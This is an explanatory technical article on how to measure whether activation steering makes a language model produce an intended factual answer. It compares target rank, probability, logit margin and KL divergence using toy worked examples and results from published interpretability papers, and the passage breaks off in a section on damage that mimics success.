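# Measuring whether activation steering produces the intended factual answer

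## How steering changes a factual answer, and four ways to measure the change

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without changing the model's weights. The model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. Steering adds another list of numbers, a vector, to those activations while the model runs, and removing the vector restores the original behaviour. Much of the work on steering has aimed at broad traits of the output, such as sentiment, toxicity or the tendency to refuse requests, but an experimenter can also use it to change a single factual answer. For example, if a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", the experimenter can look for a vector that makes it write "Canberra". If the model already writes "Canberra", the experimenter can test whether a vector makes it write something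 false. In both cases, the target is the token that steering is supposed to produce.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and a steering vector can change thousands of these probabilities at once. Reading the next word is therefore not enough to tell whether the vector worked. An experimenter can measure the target's rank, its probability, its lead over the most likely wrong answer, or how much the whole probability distribution has changed. Published papers use these measures or similar ones, and different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same vector.

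### From a prompt to a list of probabilities

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, set out the last step of that computation in its usual form. Above the final token of the prompt, at the final layer, the model holds an activation vector h. It multiplies h by the unembedding matrix, a large table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, the token's logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

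p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over every token j.

The exponential makes each score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 1 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which the division cancels. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes logits as having an arbitrary baseline for this reason. For example, a token with a logit of 5 is the most likely answer if the next highest logit is 2, but it is very unlikely if another token has a logit of 12.

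The softmax sum cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so p(i)/p(j) = exp(z(i) − z(j)). A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely, regardless of the logits in the rest of the vocabulary.

To produce text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

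A factual-recall prompt stops just before a fact, so that the next token has to supply it. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to get "Rome" from what training stored in its weights. This prompt has at least two right answers, Rome and Italy, and the same paper contrasts "in the city of" with "in the country of" to separate them. Anyone who scores a recall prompt needs a list of accepted answers first, or they will mark a correct "Italy" wrong.

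Some prompts that look like tests of recall actually test whether the model relies on its weights or on the prompt. Stoehr and colleagues steer models on prompts that first assert a falsehood, for instance that the capital of Germany is Paris, and then ask for Germany's capital. A vector that produces "Berlin" has made the model favor its weights over the prompt. This is a different task from producing "Canberra" from a bare prompt that mentions no city. They also chose questions whose competing answers are single tokens. Many names are longer, and a next-token score measures only the first token of those names.

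### What the added vector does

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation in one line:

h becomes h + αv.

Here v is the steering vector, which has as many entries as h, and α is a number that sets the strength. Setting α to 0 leaves the activations unchanged, and a negative α moves them in the opposite direction. The experimenter also chooses the layer and the token positions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly steer a middle layer, at every position of the prompt. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) adds the vector at one layer and only at the last token.

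The steering vector v is usually a difference between activations. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at a chosen layer, and took the difference. The difference from a single pair also reflects incidental wording unrelated to love or hate, so later work tends to average over many examples. In the method of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, v is the mean activation over 500 texts that express a concept minus the mean over 500 that do not. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a common variant, contrastive activation addition, which takes each activation at the last token of the input and compares two opposed datasets, such as harmful and harmless prompts.

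This method is slightly awkward for facts. Harmful prompts have harmless counterparts, but "the capital of Australia is Canberra" has no natural opposite, only many false alternatives. The mean-centring paper avoids the problem by subtracting the average activation over a sample of training text, so that v = (mean on target texts) − (mean on training texts), which requires no opposite. It also cites earlier work that steered a model into naming a country's capital. That vector represents a task, so it should work as well for France as for Australia, whereas a vector for a single fact about Australia must leave the model's answers about France unchanged.

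Stoehr and colleagues learn their vectors by gradient descent instead of computing them by subtraction. They train each vector to make the correct token score higher than a chosen wrong one at strength +1 and lower at strength −1.

However the experimenter finds v, its effect on the answer runs through the logits. The arithmetic is easiest to follow when the vector goes in at the very end, just before the unembedding matrix W. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, study this case, where the steered distribution is softmax(W(h + u) + b), with u the added vector and b a fixed offset. Put αv in place of u and multiply out. The logit of token i changes by

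α × (w(i) · v),

where w(i) is the row of W that belongs to token i and the dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors. Every token whose row has a nonzero inner product with v moves. If "Melbourne" has a row that resembles the row for "Canberra", a vector that lifts one will tend to lift the other. Entesari and colleagues point out one harmless exception: a vector that raises all logits by the same amount changes no probability at all.

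GPT2-XL, one of the models that Stoehr and colleagues use, has activation vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so adding a steering vector cannot produce an arbitrary pattern of logit changes. An experimenter who wants to raise the logit of "Canberra" by 2 and leave every other logit unchanged will generally have to accept an approximation.

When the vector is added at an earlier layer, no such simple formula exists. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, so αv remains in the sum through the final layer. But the later layers also receive altered activations, which change their outputs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues collect these changes in a remainder term, R(α), and the model rescales the total before computing the logits. In practice, the experimenter runs the steered model and examines its output.

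### Two ways to displace a correct answer

Steering can displace a correct answer in two senses.

Steering can fail on the steered prompt itself when the vector raises the target token's score but raises another wrong token's score even more. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might switch from "Sydney" to "Melbourne". The target, "Canberra", may have gained on "Sydney" or even overtaken it, but the answer is still wrong.

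The other failure occurs when steering turns a correct answer to a different prompt into a wrong one. For example, a vector that favours "Canberra" regardless of context fixes the answer to the Australian prompt, but it may also change the model's answer for the capital of New Zealand from "Wellington" to "Canberra". Measurements on the Australian prompt can't detect this error, so testing for it requires neighbourhood prompts, which ask about related subjects whose answers the vector should not change.

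Turner and colleagues ran a check of this general kind on GPT-2-XL, using a vector meant to make the model talk about weddings. They ran the model with and without the vector on 29,774 sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of general-knowledge statements, and recorded how often the expected word was among the model's top K tokens, for a range of K. The vector had a negligible effect. This is a mild test here, because weddings have little to do with most facts in ConceptNet, while a vector built to change one capital city is closely related to the facts it could damage. Also, for any K above 1, an answer that slips from first place to second still counts as intact.

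### The four measurements

Below, t is the target, P is the unsteered distribution, Q is the steered distribution, and z(i) is the steered logit of token i.

The target rank is the target's place when all tokens stand in order of probability:

rank(t) = 1 + (the number of tokens j with z(j) > z(t)).

Softmax never changes the order of tokens, so logits and probabilities give the same rank. If the target has rank 1, greedy decoding will write it. Heimersheim and Nanda count ranks from 0, so their rank 0 is rank 1 here. Accuracy and the top-K score of Turner and colleagues both come from the rank, but they record only whether the right token ranks within a cutoff.

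The target probability is the softmax value itself:

Q(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(j)).

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses the probability of the first target token as the outcome in one experiment. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) measures success by the probability of the target concept, which any steering method is expected to raise to 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report the change in probability, Q(t) − P(t), rather than the probability itself. Their targets are families of tokens that share a concept, so they also average the change over each family. A factual question usually has only one or two acceptable tokens, so there is little to average.

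The margin compares the target with its strongest competitor:

margin = z(t) − max z(j), where j runs over all tokens except the target and any other accepted answer.

The exclusion matters for prompts like the one about the Colosseum, where "Italy" would otherwise count as a wrong answer when the target is "Rome". A positive margin means that the target has a higher logit than every wrong token. Since the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, a margin of +1 means the target is about 2.7 times as likely as the highest-scoring wrong token, and a margin of −1 means the reverse. The highest-scoring wrong token can change with steering, so the experimenter has to find it again in every run.

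Many papers use a simpler variant, the pairwise logit difference. Here the experimenter names one wrong token w in advance and computes

pairwise difference = z(t) − z(w).

Stoehr and colleagues base their test of effectiveness on this quantity, with one correct and one wrong token for each prompt. It suits tests with exactly two options, such as the 36 binary-choice datasets about a model's behaviour and personality used in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025). On an open recall prompt, the model can respond with any token in its vocabulary. Since w is only one of the wrong tokens, the margin is never larger than the pairwise difference.

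KL divergence measures the distance between the whole unsteered distribution and the whole steered one:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i)), where the sum runs over every token i.

KL is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The formula doesn't include a target answer, so a large value means that the vector changed the distribution a lot, for better or worse. Papers on steering therefore tend to treat KL as a drawback to weigh against some other measure of success. Stoehr and colleagues use it to penalise interventions that disturb tokens unrelated to the task. Entesari and colleagues use it to limit what they call oversteering, where a strong vector distorts the distribution and lowers the quality of the text.

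KL is not symmetric, and both of those papers put the steered distribution first, the reverse of the formula above. KL(P‖Q) weights each token by its probability before steering, and KL(Q‖P) weights it by its probability afterwards, so KL values are comparable only when they are computed in the same direction.

Any successful edit has to raise the target's probability, and that rise alone makes the KL positive. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* therefore computes KL over an off-target distribution, which excludes the concept being changed. It also measures how much the ranking of the off-target items changes, because their order can shift while the KL stays low.

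### One prompt, three edits

This example uses invented numbers for a toy model with a five-token vocabulary, given the prompt "The capital of Australia is". The target, "Canberra", is the only accepted answer. Without steering, the model gives "Sydney" the highest logit, 4, and "Canberra" the second highest, 3.

Three steering vectors each produce a different edit. Edit A adds 2 to the logit of "Canberra" and leaves the other logits unchanged. Edit B adds 2 to "Canberra" and 4 to "Melbourne". Edit C flattens the distribution by setting the logit of "Canberra" to 1.1 and that of every other token to 1. The toy model assumes that a vector exists for each edit, which may not be true in a real model. Each cell below gives the logit, with the probability in brackets.

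| Token | Unsteered | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 4 (0.636) | 4 (0.255) | 4 (0.089) | 1 (0.196) |
| Canberra | 3 (0.234) | 5 (0.693) | 5 (0.243) | 1.1 (0.216) |
| Melbourne | 2 (0.086) | 2 (0.035) | 6 (0.661) | 1 (0.196) |
| the | 1 (0.032) | 1 (0.013) | 1 (0.004) | 1 (0.196) |
| Paris | 0 (0.012) | 0 (0.005) | 0 (0.002) | 1 (0.196) |

Before steering, the exponentials of the five logits add up to 54.598 + 20.086 + 7.389 + 2.718 + 1 = 85.791, so the probability of "Canberra" is 20.086 / 85.791 = 0.234. Edit A replaces 20.086 with exp(5) = 148.413. The total rises to 214.118, and the probability of "Canberra" becomes 148.413 / 214.118 = 0.693. "Canberra" now has the highest logit, so its rank is 1. The strongest wrong token is still "Sydney", at 4, so the margin is 5 − 4 = +1.

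For the KL divergence, start with the four tokens that Edit A left alone. Their exponentials are the same as before and only the total has grown, so for each of them P/Q = 214.118 / 85.791 = 2.496, with a logarithm of 0.9146. For "Canberra" the logarithm is lower by exactly the 2 that the edit added, which gives −1.0854. Weight these by the unsteered probabilities, 0.7659 for the four tokens together and 0.2341 for "Canberra":

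KL = 0.7659 × 0.9146 − 0.2341 × 1.0854 = 0.446 nats.

The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), is 0.472 for the same edit. All of it comes from the rise of "Canberra", because the other four tokens, when rescaled to add up to 1, have the same probabilities before and after the edit.

The same steps for the other two edits give these results:

| | Target rank | Target probability | Margin | Pairwise difference to Sydney | KL divergence (nats) |
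|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2 | 0.234 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Edit A | 1 | 0.693 | +1 | +1 | 0.446 |
| Edit B | 2 | 0.243 | −1 | +1 | 1.149 |
| Edit C | 1 | 0.216 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.607 |

Edit A improves on the unsteered model in every column that concerns the target. Results for Edits B and C vary by column. Edit B leaves the rank and margin unchanged, raises the probability slightly, and ties with Edit A on the pairwise difference. Edit C moves "Canberra" to first place but gives it a lower probability than the unsteered model does.

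## The case for judging by the target's own rank and probability

Greedy decoding writes the target only if the target has rank 1. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test prompts on which the target has rank 1. For one-token answers under greedy decoding, it therefore directly measures how often the model produces the intended answer, and anyone who prefers another score has to argue that it predicts top-1 accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda criticise rank on several grounds, but they grant that accuracy is in some sense "the metric we care about".

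Edit B in the toy example supports this argument. It put "Canberra" ahead of "Sydney", but "Canberra" stayed at rank 2 and the model still wrote the wrong city.

Rank 1 also means the same thing in every model, whether the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens or 128,000, so top-1 accuracy is convenient for comparisons. Rank 300 is not quite as comparable, because a larger vocabulary has more tokens that could come first. Knowledge editing, in which researchers change a model's weights so that it states a different fact, provides an example. In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) chose average top-1 accuracy "for rigorous evaluation" and used it to compare their method with five others on two models and two standard collections of facts.

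### Averaging ranks over many prompts

Top-k accuracy counts every prompt on which the target has rank k or better. *ConceptFormer* (2025), which describes a way to supply a language model with facts from a knowledge graph, calls this score Hit@k. It allows k above 1 because many facts have several correct phrasings, so a top-1 score can understate the model's factual knowledge. If the answer has several tokens, *ConceptFormer* uses the worst of their ranks, so a hit at k = 5 requires every token to be among the top five at its position.

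Any cutoff discards information, but averaging the ranks instead can be badly misleading. Suppose an experimenter tests a vector on ten prompts. The target moves from rank 2 to rank 1 on nine of them and falls from rank 10 to rank 5,000 on the tenth. The average rank worsens from 2.8 to 500.9, even though the target rose on nine of the ten prompts.

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
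| Target rank, nine prompts | 2 | 1 |
| Target rank, tenth prompt | 10 | 5,000 |
| Mean rank | 2.8 | 500.9 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0% | 90% |
| Top-10 accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.46 | 0.90 |

The model now writes the target on nine prompts out of ten, up from none, but the mean rank worsens from (9 × 2 + 10) / 10 = 2.8 to (9 × 1 + 5,000) / 10 = 500.9 because of the one remaining prompt. Even on that prompt, the model may not have changed much. A big vocabulary typically has thousands of unlikely tokens with similar logits, so a small drop in the target's logit can move it below many of them.

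Mean reciprocal rank avoids this problem by averaging 1/rank. A target scores 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 2, and 0.0002 at rank 5,000. The average in the example rises from (9 × 0.5 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.46 to (9 × 1 + 0.0002) / 10 = 0.90, which agrees much better with what the model writes.

However, the failure on the tenth prompt barely lowers the score. The target's fall from rank 10 to rank 5,000 takes about 0.01 off the average, while a single move from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.05. If it matters that the target ranks so low on one prompt, the experimenter needs to report that separately, for example with top-10 accuracy, which falls from 100% to 90% here.

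### Large changes that leave the rank alone

The most serious objection to rank is that it changes only when the target passes another token. Suppose only two tokens have non-negligible probability on a prompt, and the target starts 5 logits behind the other. Its probability is about 0.007. A vector that adds 4.9 to its logit raises the probability to 0.475, but the target stays at rank 2. A second vector then adds another 0.2, which raises the probability to 0.525 and moves the target to rank 1. The rank changes only with the second vector, even though the first raised the probability much more.

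Heimersheim and Nanda raise this objection about activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with one from another run to see the effect. They patched GPT-2 medium on a prompt that asks for the city of the Eiffel Tower. The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15, where its logit passed the last few competitors, and didn't respond to the other changes. Several parts of a model usually contribute to an answer. A rank-based score can make an important part look useless because its effect fell short of the threshold, and it can attribute the whole result to whichever part happened to push the target past that threshold.

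How much this matters depends on what the experimenter is trying to find out. While they are still searching for a vector, they need to be able to see a 4.9-logit gain as progress, which they can't do from rank. Once they have chosen a vector and want to know whether the model now gives the right answer, they need to know whether the target has crossed the threshold. Under greedy decoding, a user gets the same wrong answer whether the target has a probability of 0.007 or 0.475. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly recommend continuous scores for exploring and accept discrete ones for confirming a result.

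A target's rank limits its probability only loosely. If the target is at rank r, the r − 1 tokens ranked above it are each at least as likely, so its probability can't exceed 1/r. But at rank 2 its probability could be almost 0.5 or almost 0, which is a good reason to report the probability too.

### What the target's probability adds

When a program samples from the model's unmodified distribution, the target's probability is how often the target comes out. At 0.475, about 475 draws in 1,000 produce it, up from 7 at the start, so a user who sees sampled answers would notice an improvement that the target's rank did not show. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the probability of an answer as a direct reflection of how likely the model is to generate it. Many programs sharpen or flatten the distribution before sampling, which changes these frequencies.

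Unlike ranks, probabilities can also be added across accepted answers. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Athens" at 0.35, "Rome" at 0.30 and "Italy" at 0.25. With greedy decoding, the model outputs "Athens", which counts as a failure under top-1 accuracy. But "Rome" and "Italy" are both accepted answers with a combined probability of 0.55, so more than half of all samples are right.

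Another argument for probability is that damaging the model doesn't easily raise it. A vector that wrecks the model tends to spread probability over the whole vocabulary, and an even spread over 50,000 tokens gives each one a probability of 0.00002. Heimersheim and Nanda list probability among the scores that "breaking the model" doesn't falsely improve. In the toy example, Edit C brought "Canberra" to rank 1 only by flattening the distribution, so the drop in Canberra's probability described the effect better than its rank did.

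The protection is incomplete because mild damage can raise the probability of a runner-up. For example, halving every logit in the unsteered toy model lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 0.636 to 0.429 and raises that of "Canberra" from 0.234 to 0.260, although the edit doesn't specifically favour "Canberra". The rank of "Canberra" doesn't change, since halving all the logits preserves their order. An experimenter who reports both rank and probability can spot either kind of false success.

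### The same push from different starting points

The weakness of probability is that the same change to the logits can look huge or trivial. Suppose steering adds 2 to the target's logit and leaves every other logit alone. The exponentials of the other tokens don't change, so the target's odds, p / (1 − p), grow by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.39. The new probability is

p′ = 7.39p / (1 − p + 7.39p).

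| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.6 | 1.99 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 46 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a +2 change can raise the probability by 1 to 40 percentage points, depending on the baseline. The same vector will therefore look powerful when tested on facts with a middling starting probability and useless when tested on facts with a starting probability near zero. Reporting only the average change in probability hides this, so a paper should give both the starting and final probabilities. Because of the same curve, increasing the strength α may have little effect at first, then raise the probability steeply, then have little effect again.

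Log-probability, the natural logarithm of the target's probability, removes part of the problem. It equals 0 when the target is certain and becomes more negative as the target becomes less likely. Changes in log-probability depend on the ratio between the two probabilities, so going from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as going from 0.01 to 0.1. In the first row of the table, log-probability rises by 1.99, almost as much as the 2 that steering added to the logit.

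However, log-probability saturates near certainty. At a probability of 0.99 it is −0.01, so no vector can raise it by more than 0.01, however much it adds to the logit. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the log-probability levelled off after layer 17 and the probability after layer 18. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a flaw in both scores, because the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one can keep growing after both scores level off.

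Saturation seems less of a flaw when judging a factual answer than when dividing credit among a model's components. If the target's probability is already 0.99, another 2 logits would cut the errors from about 10 in 1,000 samples to between 1 and 2 and wouldn't change the greedy answer, so a score that hardly moves describes the effect fairly. The trouble with log-probability is more at the bottom of the scale. Raising the target from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds 4.6, nearly five times the gain from 0.30 to 0.76, but a user would still almost never see the answer.

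### How experiments on recalled facts keep score

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used probability to build a steering vector and accuracy to judge it. Their prompts listed several examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals, and ended with a new country for the model to complete. They recorded the average output of each attention head, a component that moves information between token positions, over many such prompts. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer revealed the task, inserted the average output of one head, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose:

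score of a head = p(correct answer, head replaced) − p(correct answer, shuffled prompt alone).

They averaged this score over prompts and tasks, kept the ten heads with the highest averages in the model GPT-J, and added those heads' average outputs together. The sum, called the function vector, represents a task such as "give the capital" rather than any particular capital.

A continuous score makes sense for choosing heads, because one head will rarely change the top answer alone. But the score also depends on the starting point, so a head can score higher on prompts where the answer was already fairly likely. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) later used the same score on 37 tasks, with 100 prompts each.

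In their final test, Todd and colleagues added the vector to prompts that contained no examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the much larger Llama 2 (70B). On the country-capital task, accuracy with the vector was 83.2%. These percentages cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, though the paper reports similar results without this filter. So of the capitals the model could already produce with ten examples, it produced 83.2% with the vector. A paper with a different filter could get a very different number from the same vector.

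Accuracy also depends on the starting point. Todd and colleagues tested a simpler vector, the average activation of a whole layer, alongside the function vector. On the shuffled prompts, where GPT-J got 39.1% right without either vector, the simpler vector reached 79.5% and the function vector 90.8%. On prompts with no examples, the simpler vector reached only 9.5% and the function vector 57.5%. Anyone who saw only the first comparison would think the two vectors were nearly equally good.

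The experiment also shows why the score has to be based on the specific correct answer rather than on any answer of the right kind. When Todd and colleagues converted the country-capital vector directly into token probabilities, the top five tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. The vector favours capitals in general, and the rest of the model has to select the one that fits the prompt.

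A more recent paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), relies mostly on top-1 success when it intervenes on recalled facts. For each token, the researchers computed a direction in the model's activations that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. To swap two concepts, they exchanged the activation's coordinates along the corresponding directions. This closely resembles steering, except that the added vector depends on the current activation.

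In one example, the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model has to infer "spider" but never writes it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations changed its top answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this on 50 factual prompts with a hidden middle step and counted a trial as a success when the answer matching the swap ranked first. The success rate was 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

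In a broader test, the researchers made the same swap under several questions. Replacing France with China, for instance, should change the capital, the language and the continent. The matching answer reached rank 1 on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 when they doubled the strength. The count doesn't distinguish a failed swap that left the new answer at rank 2 from one that barely moved it.

The same paper uses other scores for other questions. It counts how often a target reaches the top five, plots ranks before and after a swap, and tracks the median reciprocal rank as the steering strength increases. To find the depth at which a swap takes effect, it uses differences in log-probability because they can register partial effects. In one experiment, the researchers also excluded targets already among the model's top ten outputs, which is a sensible precaution because a target at rank 2 may need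 only a slight increase in probability to reach rank 1.

### Correct answers below rank 1

If the true answer sits at rank 2, or even rank 50, before any steering, the model may store the fact but fail to output it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue for this reading in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, using top-k scores from nine open models. In their main example, a model gives Seattle as the capital of Washington state while assigning a high probability to "Olympia". On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database of general knowledge, LLaMA3-8B had a top-1 score of 17.2% and a top-5 score of 57.9%.

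Those numbers probably overstate the gap. Tao and colleagues count a token as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the true answer. By that rule, "number" and "error" both match "Canberra". Accidental matches become more likely as the score includes more tokens, so the 90.5% that the same model reaches at k = 100 on the most popular entities isn't very informative. Even with exact matching, a high rank can come from guessing. A model that has learned only that Australia's capital is an Australian city could easily have "Canberra" in its top five.

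Their other experiment is more convincing because it looks at answers the model actually gives. The prompts had allowed the model to answer "unsure". When Tao and colleagues blocked the tokens for that reply, the share of correct answers on popular DBpedia entities rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for LLaMA3-70B. The models could therefore answer correctly in some cases where they had replied "unsure", but the smaller model's gain of under 4 percentage points is much less than the gap of about 40 points between its top-1 and top-5 scores.

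Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested whether an intervention can bring such answers to the top. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to factual questions. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions, so the models couldn't have learned the answers there. Before training, they sampled 128 answers from each model to every question it got wrong under greedy decoding, and counted the correct ones.

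| Correct answers among 128 samples before training | Share of failed questions answered correctly after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

In the last row, greedy decoding was wrong even though more than half of the samples were right. Different phrasings of the right answer could cause this, as "Rome" and "Italy" did above. The first row doesn't show that the model lacked the remaining facts, because an answer with a probability of 2.3% has about a one in twenty chance of never appearing in 128 draws.

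The training changed the models' weights, so these repair rates don't apply to steering. They do suggest that an answer's starting probability strongly predicts how easily an intervention can make it the top-ranked answer. An average success rate across all three rows would depend heavily on how many facts came from each.

A very low output probability still doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Gekhman and colleagues asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the true answer if it hadn't come up. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden activations, on separate questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

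They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scored higher. On this measure, the probe beat the best score based on the model's output probabilities by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also requires that no correct answer came up in any wording and that the true answer's probability is below 0.01.

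One of these questions asks who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The probe ranked the expected answer, "Volvo Buses", first, even though its probability was close to zero and it never appeared in the samples.

That first place is in the probe's ranking of a short list of complete answers, which is quite different from rank 1 among all the tokens the model could write. The probe is also given each candidate, and recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one. Gekhman and colleagues found the same difference without a probe, since the models were better at judging an answer as true or false than at generating it. Their result shows that the activations can contain information about the right answer when the output gives almost no sign of it.

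This may be common in larger models too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) profiled 13 language models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest encode over 95% of the facts. It concludes that most remaining errors in frontier models are failures of recall.

In a steering experiment, a low starting rank makes success ambiguous. If a vector lifts "Canberra" from rank 400 to rank 1, it may have helped the model recall something it already stored, or it may have promoted the word without drawing on stored knowledge. The final rank and probability would be the same in both cases. One test is to build a second vector by the same method for a false target, such as "Perth". If "Perth" reaches rank 1 just as easily, the success with "Canberra" is weak evidence that steering recovered a stored fact.

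## The case for judging by the margin over wrong answers

Target rank doesn't register a large gain that stops just short of first place, and a change in target probability depends heavily on where the target started. The margin is a difference between two logits and has neither problem. In the earlier example, the target starts 5 logits behind its only serious competitor, so its margin is −5. A vector that adds 4.9 to the target's logit moves the margin to −0.1, and a second vector that adds another 0.2 moves it to +0.1. The margin shows both increases at their actual size, and its sign shows whether the target's logit is higher than that of every wrong token.

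Heimersheim and Nanda argue for logit differences. They advise researchers to calculate several scores, because calculating a score takes almost no compute compared with running the model, but they trust the logit difference most when the scores conflict. Their argument concerns activation patching, and only part of it applies to steering.

### Why effects add up in logits

Because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, the final activation vector h is a sum, c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n). It has one term for each component of the model, mainly attention heads and feed-forward layers. Let d be the unembedding row for the target minus the row for one wrong token w. Leaving aside any fixed offset,

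z(t) − z(w) = d · h = d · c(1) + d · c(2) + … + d · c(n).

The logit difference is the sum of each component's contribution, and a steering vector adds one more term, α(d · v). Probabilities can't be split this way, because the exponential and the division in softmax mix all the terms together. The formula for the logit difference leaves out the model's final rescaling of h, which depends on the whole sum.

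Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Suppose one component always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. It then raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" by 1, whatever the other components do. Its effect on the probability of "Mary" could be large or tiny, depending on what else the experimenter has patched. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but can't easily multiply the difference by 1.5 or add 0.20 to a probability. They therefore consider logits the more natural unit.

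Effects on the logits are harder to add up when components react to one another. Some models have backup attention heads, which take over a task when an experimenter disables the head that normally does it. In one experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so a head that had added X to the logits seemed to add only 0.3X. Steering at a middle layer can cause similar reactions, so doubling α may not double the logit difference.

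The additive property is more useful for some steering questions than for others. It helps a researcher who wants to know which layer to steer, or which of ten vectors pushes hardest towards "Canberra", because the score counts equal pushes equally. The +2 push that raised the probability by 0.6 percentage points from one starting point and by 46 from another counts as 2 both times. The property helps much less in measuring how often the model is right, because a push that raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 also counts as 2 but changes almost no answers.

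### What the subtraction cancels

Since the softmax sum cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, a logit difference is also a difference between log-probabilities:

log p(t) − log p(w) = z(t) − z(w).

In the unsteered toy model, "Canberra" has a logit of 3 and a log-probability of −1.45, while "Sydney" has a logit of 4 and a log-probability of −0.45. The difference is −1 on either measure, so an experimenter who can see a model's log-probabilities but not its logits can still compute the score.

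Anything that raises both logits equally also cancels out of the logit difference. In the prompt about John and Mary, some parts of the model raise the logits of all names, because a name should come next. Those parts make "Mary" more probable without helping the model choose between Mary and John. A steering vector can have the same effect on a factual prompt. If it makes the model more likely to name a city, it may raise the logits of "Canberra" and "Sydney" alike. The probability of "Canberra" then rises, although the model is no better at telling the capital from the largest city.

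### Damage that looks like success

The logit difference can also grow because the wrong answer's logit falls. Heimersheim and Nanda find this particularly worrying in patching, where the run being patched usually starts with a high probability on the wrong answer. A patch that damages the model indiscriminately moves the output distribution towards uniform, which lowers the probability of the leading wrong answer and so improves the logit difference. They recommend checking the log-probability of each answer separately.

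The three edits of the toy model show what that check can catch. Each cell gives the change from the unsteered model.

| | Log-probability of Canberra | Log-probability of Sydney | Pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | +1.09 | −0.91 | +2.00 |
| Edit B | +0.04 | −1.96 | +2.00 |
| Edit C | −0.08 | −1.18 | +1.10 |

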